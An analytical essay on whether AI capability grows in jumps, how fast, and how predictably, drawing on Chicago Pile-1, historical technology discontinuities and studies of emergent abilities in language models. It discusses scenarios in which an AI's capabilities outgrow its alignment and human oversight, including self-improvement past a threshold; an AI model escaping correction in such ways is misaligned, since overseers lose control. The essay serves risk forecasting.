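# Continuity, speed and predictability in the growth of AI capability

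## Three properties of a growth curve and why they are confused

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction. Developers try to achieve this mainly by rewarding the behaviour they want during training, and they test the result before and after release. Nobody has shown that these methods will work for much more capable systems. Much of the argument over this question concerns whether capability grows in jumps, how fast it grows, and how well anyone can forecast it.

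The worry is that methods that work on weaker systems will fail on stronger ones before anyone can respond. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a version of it in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Pachocki argues that smarter models work with more abstract ideas and face situations further from their training, so the values they learned in training may not carry over. Pachocki considers OpenAI's then-newest model much better aligned than its predecessor, but still warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough. The best-known form is Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's capabilities begin to generalize widely but its alignment does not.

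Writers often use one word for several different things that could prevent people from responding in time. Leo Gao's *takes on takeoff* lists reasons to care about "discontinuities" in AI progress. One is that alignment techniques may stop applying after a discontinuity, which depends on how far apart two successive systems are. Another is that little or no time may pass between a warning and a catastrophe, but a steep, continuous curve would have the same effect. Gao also expects people to find it harder to know when the danger is near, which is a matter of predictability.

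The same confusion appears in company policy. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts a "discontinuous" world with a "continuous" one. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) to arrive in a single moment. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Yet OpenAI also predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and that the change will start within a few years.

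The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Its signed piece *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that people commonly misread "continuous" as "slow and gradual". It adds that "predictability alone doesn't make the situation safer" if what one can predict is upheaval. The objection is fair, though small steps between systems are a real advantage because they let developers test a method on something close to the next system, even if they don't guarantee enough time to run the test.

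### Jump, kink, speed and forecast error

Let $C(t)$ be the capability of the best AI system in existence at date $t$. There is no agreed scale for $C$, so in practice it is replaced by a stand-in, such as a benchmark score or the length of task a system can finish. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw one curve for AI capability and another for human control over it, but concede that neither has an agreed measure and that the gap between them is therefore conceptual shorthand. The gap can widen without a jump in either curve, because capability only has to grow faster than control.

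A jump, or discontinuity, is a rise in level far larger than the earlier trend would give over the same interval. If capability was rising at a rate $r$ before the date $t_0$, then a jump over the interval $\Delta$ means

$$C(t_0+\Delta) - C(t_0) \gg r\,\Delta.$$

Mathematicians define a discontinuity more strictly, as a break in the curve at a single point. Measurements are taken at separate dates, so no set of them could show such a break.

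At a kink, the level is continuous but the rate changes suddenly, so $r_{\text{after}} \neq r_{\text{before}}$. The land speed record is a fair example. The research group AI Impacts reports in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) that the record rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year until around the first jet-propelled car, and by 164 miles per hour each year afterwards. When a single straight trend is fitted to all the records, no record is more than ten years ahead of it.

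Speed is the slope in calendar time, $dC/dt$. For exponential growth, the doubling time is easier to state, and it equals $\ln 2$ divided by the growth rate. This definition of speed does not refer to an earlier trend, so a straight line can be very steep without a jump or a kink, and a curve can stay flat for decades after a single jump.

Predictability needs a forecaster. Suppose someone at the date $t-h$ issues a forecast $F_{t-h}(t)$ of the capability that AI will have at $t$. The error is

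$$e(h) = C(t) - F_{t-h}(t),$$

and the curve is predictable for that person, at that notice, if the error is small. The notice $h$ matters as much as the error. A forecast that is accurate a week ahead is little use to a regulator who needs a year. For an event, such as the day an AI first passes some test, the error is the gap between the forecast date and the real one.

A jump is easy to confuse with a forecast error because researchers usually measure a jump by extending the past trend and seeing how far the new value is from it. The size of the jump is therefore the error of a forecaster who knows only the past data and extends its trend. Other forecasters may know much more. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend. Anyone extrapolating from ships would have missed this,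 but the people laying the cable knew roughly what it would do if it worked, though they could not be sure that it would.

Sometimes nobody has enough evidence to forecast well. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judges that sudden, large and broad improvements in AI algorithms are rare, and that they are hard to forecast because there are few past cases to learn from and extending a trend does not help. Two forecasters can also have different evidence about the same curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that rapid gains might happen inside laboratories before release. Staff would then see continuous growth, while the public would see a sudden jump.

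### Scale, measure and years of trend

Whether a curve counts as continuous depends on the timescale. A plot of the best publicly available model at each date is a staircase, flat between releases and vertical on release days. Every product launch is therefore a discontinuity in the strict mathematical sense, which makes that sense unhelpful here. Over several years, the steps blend into a slope. Pachocki uses both views in a single essay. He expects "further capability jumps" in the next few years, and he also describes a steady rise in intelligence, visible over several years, as developers scale models to larger computers. Similarly, the Industrial Revolution took generations but looks like a sudden jump on a plot of world economic output over ten thousand years.

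What one needs is a measure of how big a step is compared with the steps that came before. AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump as the time the earlier trend would have needed to cover it, less the time that really passed. For a linear trend with rate $r$ and two measurements at $t_1$ and $t_2$, the years of trend are

$$J = \frac{C(t_2)-C(t_1)}{r} - (t_2-t_1).$$

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the 5 years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a release that only matches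 the trend since the last release counts as a jump of zero years, even though it appears as a step on a graph.

The units of $C$ cancel, so the measure can be used to compare ships with chess programs, but the result still depends on the choice of trend. If the 2 units a year were the current pace of exponential growth (a third of a percent a year) instead of a fixed increment, the same figures would give a jump of about 81 years. That difference is mild, and it can be much larger in real cases. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size based on the Royal Navy's largest warships, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. AI Impacts leaves the choice of curve to a researcher's judgement and separately marks as "robust" the jumps that clearly depart from a well-established trend.

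The choice of measure can matter even more. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. These cases don't provide a base rate for AI, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had at least one substantial jump, and it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are.

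Whether growth is continuous also depends on whether capability is plotted against time or against inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. It makes no such assumption about calendar time. The paper considers a large jump in capability over a short calendar time quite likely if AI takes over much of the research. Capability could still rise smoothly with inputs in that case, because the inputs would have surged. It is therefore a mistake to read the assumption as a forecast that $C(t)$ will rise gently.

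Shah and colleagues distinguish the practical consequences of surprise from those of the size of a jump. They argue that less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, up to the point where adequate protection becomes too burdensome. They accept occasional surprises as long as each stays within a narrow skill and no model goes from incapable to reliable at a dangerous task in one step.

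### The eight combinations

Dividing each property into two categories gives eight combinations. Growth counts as fast when the people who would have to act can no longer keep up, and as predictable when a stated forecaster, using the evidence then available, gave useful notice. These classifications therefore depend on whose response and whose forecast one has in mind. A curve with a kink but no jump belongs in the "no jump" rows.

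| Jump in level | Speed in calendar time | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | Slow | Foreseen |
| No jump | Slow | Unforeseen |
| No jump | Fast | Foreseen |
| No jump | Fast | Unforeseen |
| Jump | Slow | Foreseen |
| Jump | Slow | Unforeseen |
| Jump | Fast | Foreseen |
| Jump | Fast | Unforeseen |

Each row describes a logically possible combination. For example, growth can be slow and smooth yet unforeseen if forecasters expected it to stop or speed up.

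### Earlier attempts to separate the terms

Most previous work concerns takeoff, often defined as the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they take, from minutes or days (fast) to decades or centuries (slow). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts earlier than Bostrom does and concentrates on the period from AI that is below human level but already hugely influential to AI at human level.

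Christiano's "slow" is a strange word for output that doubles in four years, which is growth of about 19 percent a year. The forum writer Raemon complains, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, that readers take "slow" to mean "takes longer". Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI would feed back into AI development throughout instead of only towards the end.

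Barnett prefers the term "continuous takeoff", meaning a path roughly in line with what one would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. For its near opposite, he uses the older idea of an "epistemic horizon", a point past which present models of the future break down. This treats predictability and continuity as a single property. Barnett acknowledges the difficulty that technology moved much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone extrapolating in 1800 would have been wrong about the next hundred years, however smooth the progress was.

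In 2020, participants in online alignment forums made two further attempts to separate these properties. One distinguished discontinuous progress from progress that is merely fast. It defined progress as discontinuous if AI switches to a new mode of growth, which can appear as a jump in capability or in its rate of change. Progress is fast but continuous if a single steep trend carries on throughout. Both camps agree that capability will climb very quickly once AI reaches human level, but they disagree about how much acceleration comes before that. The distinction matters for oversight because a scheme in which weaker systems supervise slightly stronger ones might survive a very fast, smooth climb but would probably fail across a large gap in capability. However, the definition also counts a sudden change in growth rate as a discontinuity, even though such a change opens no large gap between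 one system and the next. Nor does it treat predictability as a separate property, because "continuous" already means "continues the trend we have".

The other attempt distinguished a sharp departure from the previous curve, the steepness of the curve, and the clock time that progress takes. Steepness and clock time are nearly the same property, because once the starting and finishing levels are fixed, the slope in calendar time determines how long the climb takes. The definition of speed above therefore covers both. One of the questions the three properties are supposed to answer is whether people will see AGI coming. The proposed answer is that a jump might alert people, though perhaps too late, while smooth, gentle and long progress might not alert them at all, because they get used to each change as it comes. Even this scheme therefore treats foresight as a consequence of the curve and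 leaves out the evidence a forecaster has.

Later versions have the same gap. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth (2021) separately model a discontinuity near human-level AI, an intelligence explosion (AI speeding up its own improvement until progress is almost vertical) and the rate of economic growth that follows. They say that their discontinuity need not be a mathematical one. None of the outputs they use to characterise a takeoff concerns forecasting. *Takeoff*, a chapter in an online AI safety textbook, reuses their graphs to show fast and slow curves with and without jumps. This clearly separates speed from continuity, but the chapter then describes continuity as a measure of "surprise".

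The terms may keep being confused because people's assumptions about the properties tend to go together. *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum essay on the same disputes, observes that assumptions about continuity in different dimensions are separable in principle but strongly correlated in practice, and guesses that they come less from specific observations than from deep-seated habits of doing mathematics. If so, a researcher who expects jumps in capability will also tend to expect alignment to break suddenly and without warning. This correlation is between people's expectations, and a growth curve could still combine the three properties in any of the eight ways.

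## The first nuclear reactor: an abrupt change calculated in advance

Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, was a stack of graphite and uranium in a racquets court under a University of Chicago sports stadium. The physicist Enrico Fermi and colleagues built it layer by layer in the autumn of 1942 and first ran it on 2 December. Each layer changed the pile's properties only slightly, but at about the 56th its behaviour changed completely. The team had calculated in advance where this would happen.

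### The multiplication factor

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus sometimes splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. The rest cause further splits, so the neutrons come in generations. The multiplication factor $k$, in the definition used in *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), is the number of neutrons produced in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Starting from $N_0$ neutrons, the number after $n$ generations is

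$$N = N_0\,k^n.$$

A chain reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will have died out after a thousand generations if $k = 0.99$, but will have grown to about 21 million neutrons if $k = 1.01$.

Uranium also gives off a few neutrons without being struck, so a pile is never completely quiet. If $S$ such neutrons appear in each generation and $k$ is below 1, the population settles at a steady level:

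$$S + Sk + Sk^2 + \dots = \frac{S}{1-k}.$$

That is ten times $S$ at $k = 0.9$, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. At $k = 1$ the sum has no finite value, and above 1 the population grows until something stops it.

Fermi's team raised $k$ by making the pile bigger, so that a smaller share of the neutrons reached the surface and escaped. $k$ rose smoothly as the pile grew, and the uranium and graphite themselves don't change when $k$ passes 1. The pile's behavior changes in kind there entirely because the multiplication by $k$ is repeated.

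According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), when experiments to measure $k$ began in July 1941, nobody knew whether it could exceed 1, because some neutrons would leak out and impurities would absorb others.

### Forecasting the critical layer

Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that stayed secret until 1951, explains how the team tracked the pile's approach to the threshold. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and the next morning they measured its activity, $A$. Because $A$ grows without limit as the pile nears its critical size, Fermi plotted $R^2/A$ instead, where $R$ is the pile's effective radius. If the material were only good enough to reach $k = 1$ in an infinitely large pile, $A$ would grow in proportion to $R^2$ and the ratio would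 stay constant. With better material, the ratio falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

| Layer | Activity of the foil, $A$ | $R^2/A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the readings at layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. A forecast from earlier readings would have been less accurate. The line through layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, seven layers too soon. The crews laid all 57 layers between the middle of November and 1 December, so the error is about two days. It is on the safe side, because the builders would have expected the threshold before it came.

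The forecasts made before building began erred the other way. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, reports that the pile reached critical size at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team had planned a full sphere, and had put up a cloth tent so that they could remove the air if the pile fell short. Tests on smaller stacks had underestimated $k$ by about 0.003 or 0.004 in Fermi's reckoning, at least five times the margin by which the finished pile exceeded 1. Theory established that there was a threshold and what to measure, and the readings then located it. Without those readings, a team building the planned sphere would have crossed the threshold unexpectedly.

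The team also took precautions in case its calculations were wrong. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, they slid strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile, removing them once a day to check progress. Any one strip could hold the pile below the threshold. On 2 December they withdrew the last strip in steps. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* recounts that at each step Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the trace would level off, and was right each time. Before the final step, he said this time the reaction would sustain itself.

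### Delayed neutrons and the speed of growth

With all the cadmium out, $k$ was about 1.0006 and the intensity of the reaction doubled roughly every minute. Some later accounts give a doubling time of two minutes. Fermi gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, but physicists normally use this term for the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. On that reading the doubling time is about 83 seconds, which roughly fits Fermi's other figure of roughly a minute.

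A minute is a surprisingly long doubling time. By the formula, doubling at $k = 1.0006$ takes $\ln 2/\ln 1.0006$, or about 1,156 generations. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they are released at the instant a nucleus splits, and in a pile of this type they cause the next split within roughly a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a second. If all the neutrons had been prompt, their number would have doubled in about a second at most, and perhaps in a tenth of a second.

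It took so much longer because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons are "delayed", meaning that the radioactive fragments of earlier splits emit them, typically seconds later. Without them, the pile's multiplication factor would have been about $1.0006 \times 0.9935 = 0.994$, which is below 1. Every chain of prompt neutrons (those released immediately) therefore died out, and the reaction could grow only as fast as delayed neutrons arrived to start new chains. Though few, the delayed neutrons lengthened the average generation to about a twentieth of a second.

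This left the operators plenty of time. When a control strip was one centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. Fermi reports that they could hold the pile at a steady level by hand, occasionally moving the strip a centimetre or two. Safety rods would drop in automatically if the intensity passed a set limit. The rods ended the first run at about half a watt.

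A second threshold lies at a $k$ of about 1.0065, where prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction. Beyond it, according to the Los Alamos report *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, the neutron population doubles in a small fraction of a second and the reaction is explosive in character. *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of the experiments that explored this region, notes that a nuclear weapon has to operate there. Chicago Pile-1 went less than a tenth of the way from the first threshold to the second.

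Over a few seconds, the start of the reaction is a kink, because the intensity starts growing without a leap and does not level off. Over an afternoon it is a jump, since half an hour of doubling every minute would multiply the intensity a billionfold. On either timescale the change was abrupt, foreseen and slow enough to control, and each of these features could have been different without the others changing. If $k$ had been taken past 1.0065, the pile would have crossed the same threshold at $k = 1$, and the same physicists could have calculated it, but they would have had no time to respond. In a pile built by people who knew nothing of neutrons, the reaction would have grown as slowly as in Fermi's, but nobody would have foreseen the threshold. And if the graphite had been too impure for $k$ ever to reach 1, adding layers would have brought steady gains and no abrupt change.

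### The pile as a model for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long used the pile as a model of an AI that improves itself. The counterpart of $k$ is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If it is below 1, a burst of self-improvement fizzles out. If it is above 1, each round is bigger than the last, and the AI might become far more capable soon after crossing the threshold. Yudkowsky also often cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, to argue that poor results below a threshold are weak evidence of what lies above it. I think the table above qualifies this. Fermi too had seen only systems below the threshold, but he could work out from them where it lay because he knew from theory which quantity to plot.

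Sammy Martin, who wrote one of the takeoff models mentioned earlier with Eth, treats nuclear weapons as an exception to the usual pattern of technological progress. Most technologies depend on many small innovations and work tolerably with a few of them missing, so progress usually looks smooth. Martin describes two kinds of exception. Sometimes hardly anyone is working on the problem, as with early aircraft, so a small team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Sometimes physics prevents the technology from working at all until everything is in place, and the fission chain reaction is the purest example. Martin doubts that AI fits either description, because it is too valuable for people to neglect and an AI slightly worse at AI research should still speed up that research a little. Anyone who expects a jump therefore needs a separate argument that AI has something like a critical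 mass.

This is a good reply to the claim that self-improvement will suddenly switch on, but it doesn't rule out a kink. A pile below the threshold already multiplies the neutrons it is given, and its behaviour still changes at $k = 1$. Partial success does provide warning, however. The activity of Fermi's foils rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, while the pile was still safely below the threshold.

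The main problem with the analogy is that nobody has an equation that gives an equivalent of $k$ for AI. Physicists can define $k$ for any pile, estimate it before it reaches the critical value, and say in advance what that value is. For AI, there is no agreed way to count improvements, and little reason to expect each one to lead to the same number of further improvements. A neutron in the thousandth generation meets nearly the same uranium as one in the first, whereas researchers may use up the easy discoveries and find the next ones harder. The closest thing to $k$ in this debate is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which Yudkowsky (2013) poses as a set of open questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

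In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi's experiment avoided disaster because the scientists understood the pile, even though it lacked most of what people now think of as safety measures. They think people are very far from modelling AI even a fraction as well. They also imagine a sceptic who sees no need to worry about the pile while scientists still disagree on where the threshold is. They answer that such disagreement is a reason to worry more, because it shows that nobody yet knows what they are doing.

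That answer is sound if there is already good reason to believe in a threshold. For uranium there was, from 1939, when experiments showed that splitting nuclei release extra neutrons. For AI, the lack of an equation weakens both the case that a threshold exists and the hope of seeing it coming. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that Fermi could have been wrong. Even with good equations, physicists could miss an important reaction. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 gave about three times the expected yield because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would be inert.

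### How often technologies jump

Without an equation to predict a jump, one can still ask how often technologies have jumped in the past. The AI Impacts survey, the source of the years-of-trend measure, is the most thorough attempt to find out. Its researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each candidate, they looked for a quantity with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton a person could clean in a day. The 38 trends came from 21 case studies.

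They found jumps of at least a hundred years in 15 of the 38. But many of these trends were irregular or had few data points, so a record could seem far ahead of the trend only because the trend was unclear. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had a jump that was both this large and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons.

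Explosives are the case closest to Chicago Pile-1. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that over about a thousand years explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised this to about 4,500 times. Grace suggests several features that might explain the jump. Fission was a new source of energy, far more concentrated than a chemical one. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than earlier explosives research. By the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build them. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass. One case can't show how much each of these mattered, and an AI might share some of them, most easily the spending, without the others.

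A threshold can also cause a jump without a chain reaction. Until 1919 ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aircraft were getting faster, but they could not compete until one could fly the whole distance without stopping, and by then it was about four times as fast as the best liners. The first intercontinental missile made a similar jump in 1957. A missile has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean unpowered, so the first one able to do so was bound to be much faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have forecast this jump, even though it would have surprised someone watching only the fastest way to deliver a weapon.

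Fermi's physics made an abrupt change foreseeable, but theory can also give researchers a reason not to expect one. Some materials lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Under the accepted theory, from 1957, this could not happen at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 a ceramic lost its resistance at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

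Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not the whole point of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, against 0.7 for the other 22. Of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product does its job, none had a jump of a hundred years. This suggests that a single benchmark is more likely to jump than AI's overall usefulness, although six trends is a very small sample. Grace also counted 15 trends with sharp changes in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, but Grace describes it as a quick observation that needs checking.

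These results are hard to turn into a base rate for AI. Clear, large jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which would mean a 1 percent chance in a decade, yet they accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. The yearly rate includes long stretches of history in which almost nothing happened, so the share of progress is probably the better guide to a field that progresses quickly. Both figures are upper bounds for an ordinary technology, but it is less clear that they are too high for AI, because the dispute is over whether AI is an ordinary technology in this respect.

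The survey included only two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years long.

Ten years is also a strange cutoff for AI. It makes sense for finding unusual advances in ships or bridges, where a few years of progress rarely changed much. An AI system two years ahead of its trend would not qualify as a jump in the survey, but developers who had counted on those two years to prepare would have lost all their time to respond.

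## Sudden abilities in language models: a jump in the score or in the skill?

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and the average error falls very regularly as models get larger. Individual skills seemed to behave differently. In 2022 researchers, mostly at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. A year later three Stanford researchers replied that many of these jumps came from how people had scored the answers. Both groups treated suddenness and unpredictability as going together, but later evidence suggests that one can occur without the other.

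### Arithmetic at 13 billion parameters

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Each model saw two solved problems before answering a new one. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The score then rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but only at about $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion parameters.

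The threshold depended on the family of models as well as on the skill. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where a LaMDA model with 137 billion and a GPT-3 model with 175 billion had not. The older models' failures therefore did not show that these tasks needed more than 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason for PaLM's success.

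Even a model's own developers could misjudge the effect of scale. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected its basic design was the cause and proposed trying a different one. PaLM later beat chance with roughly ten times the compute and no major change of design.

Wei and colleagues plotted skill against compute, not dates, so these thresholds are jumps relative to compute. Whether users also see a jump over time depends on how much developers increase compute from one model to the next. If each new model used 10% more compute than the last, a skill of this kind would emerge over several releases, but if each used ten times more, the skill could be absent from one release and strong in the next.

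### How exact-match scoring bends a smooth curve

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the examiner gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If the errors are independent,

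$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

For an answer ten tokens long, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and a model's errors on each token are independent, raising its per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to its exact-match score, while an improvement half that size, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds 49. Tests with few questions exaggerate the effect. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually get nothing right on a test of a hundred questions, so it will seem to lack the skill altogether.

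To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, the skill appeared abruptly for answers of four or five digits. They then marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct the answer, and on this measure performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. The arithmetic was therefore not an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues' definition, because the small models already had some of the skill.

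Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gave full credit if the model put its highest probability on the right option and none otherwise. When they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump and switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps deliberately in a family of image-compressing networks. The networks improved steadily, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted a picture as correct only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

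The rescoring is the stronger evidence because it leaves the models' answers unchanged. The 92 percent figure is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how many of the tests used those two measures. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the loss, which falls gradually as the model gives more probability to the correct text, was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they noted that one could not predict from this at what scale the scores would start to rise sharply.

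### When pass or fail is the right score

Finding a smooth measure of a skill does not remove a threshold that exists in the world, just as Fermi's plot of $R^2/A$ made the pile's threshold easier to forecast but did not remove it. A program either runs or crashes, and an attacker who has nine of a password's ten characters right still can't log in. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps and each has to work, the table above gives the attacker's chance of success. Improving an AI's success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.95 then raises its chance of breaking in from about 11% to about 60%.

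Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities may truly emerge, and that the best measure may depend on human preferences, which could have thresholds of their own. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt on a yes-or-no measure and gradual on a finer one. The yes-or-no measure is often the one that matters for assessing harm.

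This supports the claim that emergent abilities appear sharply, but they may still be predictable. Someone who tracks the per-step success rate on a ten-step task can calculate that the whole task will succeed half the time once that rate reaches about 0.93. For a hundred-step task, the rate must reach about 0.993. When errors are this rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that an AI finishes half the time. This is one reason to measure AI systems by task length, as the evaluation group METR does.

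On real tasks, an AI that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose early mistakes spoil later steps may do worse. People can also have an AI attempt the same task many times. An AI that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so a thousand independent attempts give it a 62 percent chance of at least one success. If failure has no consequences and success is easy to recognise, an AI can become dangerous while its exact-match score is still almost zero. A test of a hundred questions would probably not detect the ability.

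### Jumps that survive a graded measure

Some jumps remain when a graded measure replaces all-or-nothing scoring, so that kind of scoring cannot be the cause of every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points during their training on two multiple-choice exams, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it used the Brier score and the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. All three began to improve noticeably only after the model's overall training loss had fallen below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

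Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. Training starts from random parameter values, so changing the "seed" that generates them produces a different model from the same recipe. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. The groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced exact match with a measure calculated from the loss. As the models grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would have seen a sudden jump at the first size where the model happened to succeed.

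Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They scrambled its last layers with 80 different seeds and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most of the 80 models failed almost completely. With 10 percent they split into two groups, and above 20 percent they all reached at least the level of guessing. A version three times larger reliably reached that level at 10 percent. The models mainly learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a modest skill, but the split persisted when the researchers measured performance by the loss.

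The results don't fully support either side of the original dispute. The jump in a single run is real, but the probability of success changes smoothly, and a forecaster needs many runs to estimate it. Developers of the largest models usually cannot afford more than one full-size run. Near the threshold, even a perfect forecast could give them only the probability that their run would succeed.

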